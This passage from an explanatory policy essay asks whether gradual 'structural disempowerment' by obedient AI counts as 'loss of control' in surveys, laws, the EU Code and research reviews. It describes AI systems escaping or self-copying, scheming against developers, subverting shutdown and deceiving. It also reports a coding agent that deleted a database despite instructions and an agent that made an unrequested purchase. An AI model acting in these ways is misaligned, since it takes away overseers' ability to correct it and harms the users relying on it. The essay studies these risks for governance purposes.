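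Adding these figures would be a mistake. If one person put misalignment at 9% and loss of agency at 6%, the probability of at least one of them could be anywhere from 9% to 15%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for joint probabilities, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so different people supplied the two numbers.

Saeri and colleagues' definition of catastrophe also differs from lasting disempowerment, since it requires more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A $150 billion crash caused by automated trading would qualify even if the market recovered within a year. The threshold makes a large difference. In earlier forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, although the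 forecasters were also different people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster that meets their threshold than a gradual social change that does. If so, the survey may understate the likelihood of structural catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more concrete political forecast, in which experts saw about a 25% chance that two more of the world's largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress were rapid. Such a slide could weaken citizens' ability to correct their governments. But an ambitious president could also cause one with very little use of AI, and citizens have often restored democracy after losing it.

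*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 AI models, which also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four categories, including loss of control and competition. A future in which competition leads firms to deploy a system that then escapes fits both of those categories but can be counted under only one. The models' answers probably reflect published surveys of researchers, so they are not independent evidence.

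### Does the wider count inflate the risk?

A critic could reasonably object that the forecaster's estimate rose from 5% to 13% although the forecaster had learned nothing new. Most people who hear that there is a 13% chance of losing control of AI will picture machines that refuse to be switched off, but eight of those 13 percentage points come from futures in which every machine can be switched off. The public would be more alarmed than the evidence justifies, and might later feel deceived on learning that most of the figure concerned banks, tax offices and elections.

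Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticized the 2023 survey, arguing that AI Impacts' framing of its question promoted the idea of an existential threat. It also reported critics' view that speculation about the distant future distracts from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to general criticism of its surveys by saying that misunderstandings lead people to underestimate how robust the method is. But even a sound method for choosing respondents and combining their answers would leave the question just as broad.

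The charge has some force, because the question mentions extinction before disempowerment, and readers may remember only extinction. But the surveys do not show that asking about more outcomes raises the estimates. In 2023, the question that specified uncontrollable AI got a higher median answer than the general one. Public alarm may therefore depend more on how vividly a question describes a danger than on how many outcomes it covers.

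Defenders of the wide count can reply that the narrow count leaves out a comparable harm. A government that plans only for the five futures with an active loss of control will be unprepared for eight others in which its citizens may lose just as much. If forecasters leave structural disempowerment to other fields, and economists and political scientists do not estimate it either, no estimate will include it, which is nearly the case now.

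The strength of this reply depends on whether the harms are comparable. It is persuasive for absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford food or land. If that happens in two of the eight futures, a count of comparable harms comes to 7%. For relative disempowerment, the reply is persuasive only to readers who agree with Kulveit and colleagues that losing influence is a disaster even for people who live well. The reply is also a better argument for estimating structural disempowerment than for giving it any particular name. An insurer that added floods to its fire figures would better estimate the total damage to houses, but the figures would be less useful to fire brigades.

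Publishing the parts would answer most of this objection. The forecaster could report 3% for an active loss of control alone, 8% for structural disempowerment alone and 2% for both, and readers could add up whichever they needed. Christiano's figures show that this takes only a few lines. It would be harder in a survey, because each extra question takes respondents' time and asking about specific routes may push the answers up. AI Impacts could check for this by asking some respondents the general question and others about the separate parts, then seeing whether the separate estimates add up to more than the general one.

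## How reports, laws and reviews classify it

Forecasters can publish separate figures for escape and disempowerment and let readers add them up, but legislators have to choose a wording, because it determines which companies must test, report or plan. Most of the wordings so far describe an AI system that escapes the control of the people running it, which does not happen in the society of obedient systems.

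### Laws and bills

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, known as frontier models. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), lists loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury among the "critical safety incidents" that large developers must report, normally within 15 days of discovery. The law also covers catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly committee analysis puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes evading the control of the model's developer or user in that list.

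None of this applies to the competing banks. Their systems don't evade anyone, a town that has lost its say over credit hasn't suffered an injury or property damage, and the loss came from twenty years of separate decisions rather than a single incident.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also lists loss of control as a critical safety incident and does not require an injury. But it refers to loss of control "of such model", so the question is still whether one particular model has escaped control.

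The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a much longer definition. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system does any of seven things, such as breaking its operators' rules, working beyond the scope they intended, pursuing goals they did not intend or subverting a shutdown mechanism. Read literally, this includes a customer service program that starts recommending restaurants. It also includes the lending system that its bank scored on first-year repayments, if the system pursues a goal the bank never intended. The definition excludes the corrected version, which makes the bank a profit while small shops close, although that version may do the town more harm.

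The bill does cover some of the harms that structural disempowerment would cause, but it classifies them separately from loss of control. It lists "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as another kind of adverse incident. The Department of Energy would have to collect data on how likely both kinds are.

The weakness is that the department would collect the data by testing one advanced system at a time, and a test of one lending system shows little about what happens when a thousand banks adopt it. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, possibly before a slow process had produced anything to measure.

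### The European Code of Practice

Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Code defines loss of control as the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its next sentence, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception and power-seeking. The list does not include competition between users of AI, but it need not be complete, since the wording is only that risks "may emerge" from these sources.

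The definition's main sentence is a bigger obstacle. A bank can direct its lending system and switch it off, and the underlying model's supplier can modify or withdraw the model. Someone could argue that an ability nobody dares to use hardly counts, since withdrawing the model might stop lending across the country. Still, the definition concerns what people can do to a model, and the public's difficulty is with the banks.

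A provider could also consider structural disempowerment without calling it loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these can include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being, such as harm to democratic processes.

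The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, offers some support for this reading. Signatories agree to consider how fast people are adopting models when they identify risks, which suits a danger that grows with adoption. But the chapter binds only providers of the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed when drafting it that this would mean about 5 to 15 companies. They also treat systemic risk as specific to capabilities at or beyond the frontier. The chapter might therefore not cover a cheap, older model that assesses loans well enough, however many banks used it.

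### Emergency plans and research agendas

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A case where a bank employee has forty seconds to approve each of an AI system's loan decisions partly fits this definition, because the oversight is poor and nobody intended the public to lose its influence. But the system is doing what the bank wants, so better oversight by the bank would not change the system's decisions.

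Their recommendations for detection, escalation and containment also assume an emergency. They include training exercises for AI developers and containment measures that developers can use quickly. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Setting one for structural disempowerment would be even harder, because no particular loan or law would mark its beginning.

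The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists and officials draw up at international meetings, comes closest to including structural disempowerment. Its 2025 edition defined loss of control in almost the same words as that year's International AI Safety Report, which left open whether structural disempowerment counts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, keeps the definition but specifies that loss of control includes "passively ceding control". Citing Kulveit and co-authors, it adds that loss of control could happen gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

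This inclusion has had little effect on the priorities. The report covers technical research but not AI policy research. The loss-of-control priorities in its summary for policymakers include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. According to the report, it would be valuable to understand gradual disempowerment and to have "informed conversations" about keeping human control over institutions. Research on labour, inequality and market concentration appears in a separate section on AI's effects on society.

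| Text | Who would have to act | Is structural disempowerment loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Developers of systems above a computing threshold, and the Department of Energy | No, but some of its effects count as another kind of incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced models | Probably not, but it could count as another systemic risk |
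| RAND's 2025 report | Governments and AI developers | No, on the most natural reading |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Researchers and their funders | Unclear |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Researchers and their funders | Yes |

### How research reviews inherit the boundary

Researchers who review the field often start from definitions like these when deciding which works to include. For their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works for scenarios, meaning detailed accounts of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted any of four definitions, taken from the EU Code, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. They then dropped any scenario whose outcome was too vague for them to estimate its economic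 cost.

Of the twelve that remained, four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in damage to critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

Stix and colleagues use these scenarios to distinguish three degrees. "Deviation", which they do not regard as loss of control, covers harm that is small and easy to contain, as when a coding system deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain, and includes eight of the 12 scenarios. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and includes the four extinction scenarios. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in costs, a figure they adapted from an American government assessment of national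 risks.

Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study in a footnote, citing "its uncertain nature". Extinction is also uncertain, but its harm is much easier to quantify. They acknowledge that this may have distorted their sample, in which extinction makes up a third of the scenarios.

Structural disempowerment would probably have failed the cost filter even without the footnote. In the earlier example, people's income doubled while their share of total income collapsed, and an economist estimating the cost might record a gain. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt, so a mild but permanent harm cannot score low on severity and high on persistence.

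Their account of strict loss of control suggests that it includes disempowerment. They set its boundary at existential catastrophe, the point at which humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". That describes permanent disempowerment at least as well as it describes extinction. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose beginning is hard to date.

In their theory, competitive delegation leads society to a "state of vulnerability", as economic and strategic pressure pushes people to give AI systems more access and more important tasks. Loss of control then requires a catalyst, either a misaligned system or some other malfunction. The society of obedient systems would therefore be vulnerable but would not have lost control until something malfunctioned.

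Uuk and colleagues, who judged loss of control "weakly plausible" after reviewing 19 studies, exclude delegation more directly. They use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification of four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting to be told.

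Uuk and colleagues study failures of implicit and intention-based control and exclude the other two types, which they say raise separate safety problems. Yet they summarize Yampolskiy as arguing that handing all decisions to AI would itself lead to loss of control. They had good reason to narrow the study, but a reader who knows only the headline finding could easily think "weakly plausible" applies to every kind of loss of control.

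The review also advises regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. Following that advice would give structural disempowerment the lowest priority, because nobody has assessed it in the same way. Uuk and colleagues partly guard against this by asking regulators not to expect the same standard of evidence for risks with different causal structures.

Barrett and colleagues mention both sudden escapes and gradual disempowerment, and their method suits the gradual kind better than most methods do. They use a safety engineering technique that treats an organisation as layers of controllers, each of which keeps something within safe limits. For the banks, managers would control the lending system, a regulator the managers, and parliament the regulator. An analyst would check whether each layer receives the information it needs and can still act on it. They stress that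 every AI in such a structure might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to harm.

However, they apply the method only to a simple control system. They leave systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later, and the ten competing firms have both features. Their worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Even if the agency kept perfect control of its agents, the people whose messages it read might still be losing influence over the state.

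Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) defines loss of control more widely, as people no longer controlling an AI system "and its impacts". The lending systems fit this definition because the public cannot control their impacts. But the map covers only misaligned systems that scheme against their developers and carry out the harmful steps themselves. This limit is sensible for a study of automated AI research, but it again leaves out disempowerment that the definition includes.

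### Does a shared name confuse the remedies?

The main objection to counting structural disempowerment as loss of control is that, if its causes differ from those of an AI agent's escape, it needs different remedies. Engineers can test and contain an agent, but a society of obedient systems needs competition rules, labour policy and democratic reform. Putting both problems under one name could misdirect money and attention, and too many false alarms would lead people to ignore the term.

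The immediate causes differ, since the server agent has a tendency that nobody wanted and the lending systems do not, but some of the deeper causes are the same. A company that fears its rivals may release an agent before testing it properly, and may also dismiss the staff who used to check its decisions. According to Stix and colleagues, the pressure that leads people to depend on AI also gives a malfunctioning system the access it needs to do great harm.

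The remedies overlap in part, as a comparison of the two original examples shows.

| Measure | Server agent that copies itself | Competing banks with obedient systems |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for deception before release | Helps, if the agent cannot recognise the test | No effect, since no system deceives its owner |
| Limit what each system may do without approval | Helps | Helps if every bank must do it |
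| Give human reviewers time and power to overrule | Helps, if they can see what the agent is doing | Helps only if the bank can afford to let them |
| Make all banks follow the same lending rules | Little effect | Helps |
| Support people whose wages fall | No effect | Protects their income but not their influence |

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting the settings in which people deploy AI, the tools they give it and the permissions it has. These limits would also slow delegation. But a bank gains little from restricting its own system if its competitors don't restrict theirs, so slowing delegation requires someone who can impose the limits on all of them. Structural disempowerment and loss of control to a misaligned AI therefore differ less in the measures they call for than in who has the power to make those measures work.

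A shared name need not lead people to choose the wrong remedy. In aviation, "loss of control" can describe any aircraft that departs from its intended flight path, whether because of ice, a mechanical fault or the pilot. Investigators put these accidents in one category and then look for the cause of each. Nuclear regulators use the phrase for both a runaway chain reaction and a missing radioactive source. These problems have almost nothing in common, and people don't respond to one as if it were the other. Stix and colleagues, who collected these uses, think they vary too much to offer much help in defining the term for AI. But the variety also suggests that people can cope with a broad term when they have separate procedures for each case.

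AI policy has few such procedures so far, which makes confusion more likely. The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses "loss of control" for both problems. It neglects one of them rather than confusing the two, since nearly all its detailed priorities concern the active kind. A regulator with a single budget for loss of control might do the same and spend it on model testing, where progress is easier to show.

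Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. They mainly have small failures in mind, such as an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Structural disempowerment would not be a small failure. The Hawley and Blumenthal definition is more likely to cause such false alarms, because it covers almost any system that breaks a rule.

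Counting structural disempowerment as loss of control could also weaken the term through overuse. Someone could point to a closed bank branch or an automated benefits office every month and call it the start of losing control, and nobody could show for decades whether they were right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a loss of control too gradual to notice as the most dangerous scenario, and calls for systematic monitoring instead of rushed action in a crisis. Monitoring would address the problem of overuse only if the monitors decided in advance what would count as a warning, such as officials overruling an AI system less often, and were prepared to report that nothing had changed.

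### Who would be responsible for the excluded risk?

The usual reply to the objection is that categories based on outcomes are common, and that a risk left out of the category may end up with nobody responsible for it. The aviation example supports the first point, but whether the second holds depends on which institutions already deal with parts of the problem.

Several authorities already deal with parts of structural disempowerment. Competition authorities examine mergers, labour ministries deal with redundancies, and electoral commissions protect voting. But a competition authority can usually ask whether one merger would raise prices, not whether AI lending at every bank will leave voters with less influence over the economy. Each authority might do its job well while none examines the combined effect.

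The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted in a forum post about her book *Engineering a Safer World*, says that responsibility for safety has to be distributed appropriately across the whole system, and that government has to step in if companies cannot or will not do their part. She would prefer companies to take responsibility themselves, and warns that standards can take years to change. A bank alone cannot protect the public's collective influence over credit, so on this principle the task falls to government, which may need a long time to act.

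Three research reviews leave out structural disempowerment, each for a sensible reason. Stix and colleagues cannot estimate its cost, and Uuk and colleagues study only individual systems. Google DeepMind's paper on risk areas leaves structural risks to others because developers are badly placed to deal with them. A government that relied on these three works alone would get no assessment of the danger.

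Changing the definition of loss of control would not necessarily fill the gap. Suppose California added structural disempowerment to the incidents that developers must report within 15 days. A developer would have to report an event that has no specific date, that other companies caused, and that it cannot observe. It would either report nothing or send a general account of the economy each year. The duty would have to fall on a body that can observe the whole market, such as a central bank or a statistics office.

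A body can be responsible for a risk that isn't classed as loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, for example, would make the Department of Energy collect data on the erosion of labour markets under a separate name. Responsibility depends on whether a body's mandate includes the risk and whether that body has the means to study it. The department would have the mandate but perhaps not the means, since testing models is a poor way to study labour markets.

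### Four ways to settle the terminology

One option is to keep a single term and name its subtypes, as the International AI Safety Report did in 2025 with active and passive loss of control. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* also describes an active route and a passive one. Naming the subtypes allows precise claims. For example, the House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, *active* loss of control will become a significant risk, a statement that doesn't cover the passive kind.

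Subtypes of loss of control are easily overlooked. The International AI Safety Report moved the passive kind into a footnote within about a year. The active and passive subtypes also don't properly cover structural disempowerment, which can happen while every owner watches its systems closely. Covering it would require a third subtype, and people would have to use the full name every time.

Another option is to reserve "loss of control" for active cases. This fits California's law and most of the other texts, and engineers can test for it, but it is slightly too narrow. The system that deleted a database may have had no tendency to undermine anyone, and Stix and colleagues think such malfunctions could cause a catastrophe even if researchers solved alignment. If humanity irrevocably handed its government to an AI after an informed vote, no one could control the system, even though it had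 never resisted. A better rule would reserve the term for cases in which people can no longer control a particular system, whatever the reason.

A graded scale, like the three degrees of Stix and colleagues, separates a deleted database from a catastrophe but does not distinguish causes. Extinction after an escape and extinction through the automated companies in Critch's story would receive the same grade, though preventing them might take different measures. Stix and colleagues suggest that others could measure severity by health or well-being instead of money, but comfortable people without influence would score well on both. To register structural disempowerment, a scale would have to measure influence, for example by how often a change in public opinion leads to a change in policy.

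The last option is to give structural disempowerment a separate name and list it beside loss of control. This is the easiest option to write into law, because each duty can go to someone able to carry it out. A developer would answer for a model's escape, and a ministry for the effects of delegation across a market. But busy officials may treat whatever comes second on the list as optional. The EU Code shows how this can happen, since it requires every provider to assess loss of control but leaves providers to identify structural disempowerment themselves.

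The best choice depends on what a document is for. Laws that bind developers work better with a narrow term, since nobody can comply with a duty to prevent other people's competition. Reviews and research agendas benefit more from covering both kinds under separate names, provided they give each its own priorities. The 2026 Singapore Consensus already names them separately. A future edition could give each its own priorities by adding studies of delegation to its research list, although that would mean including some policy research.
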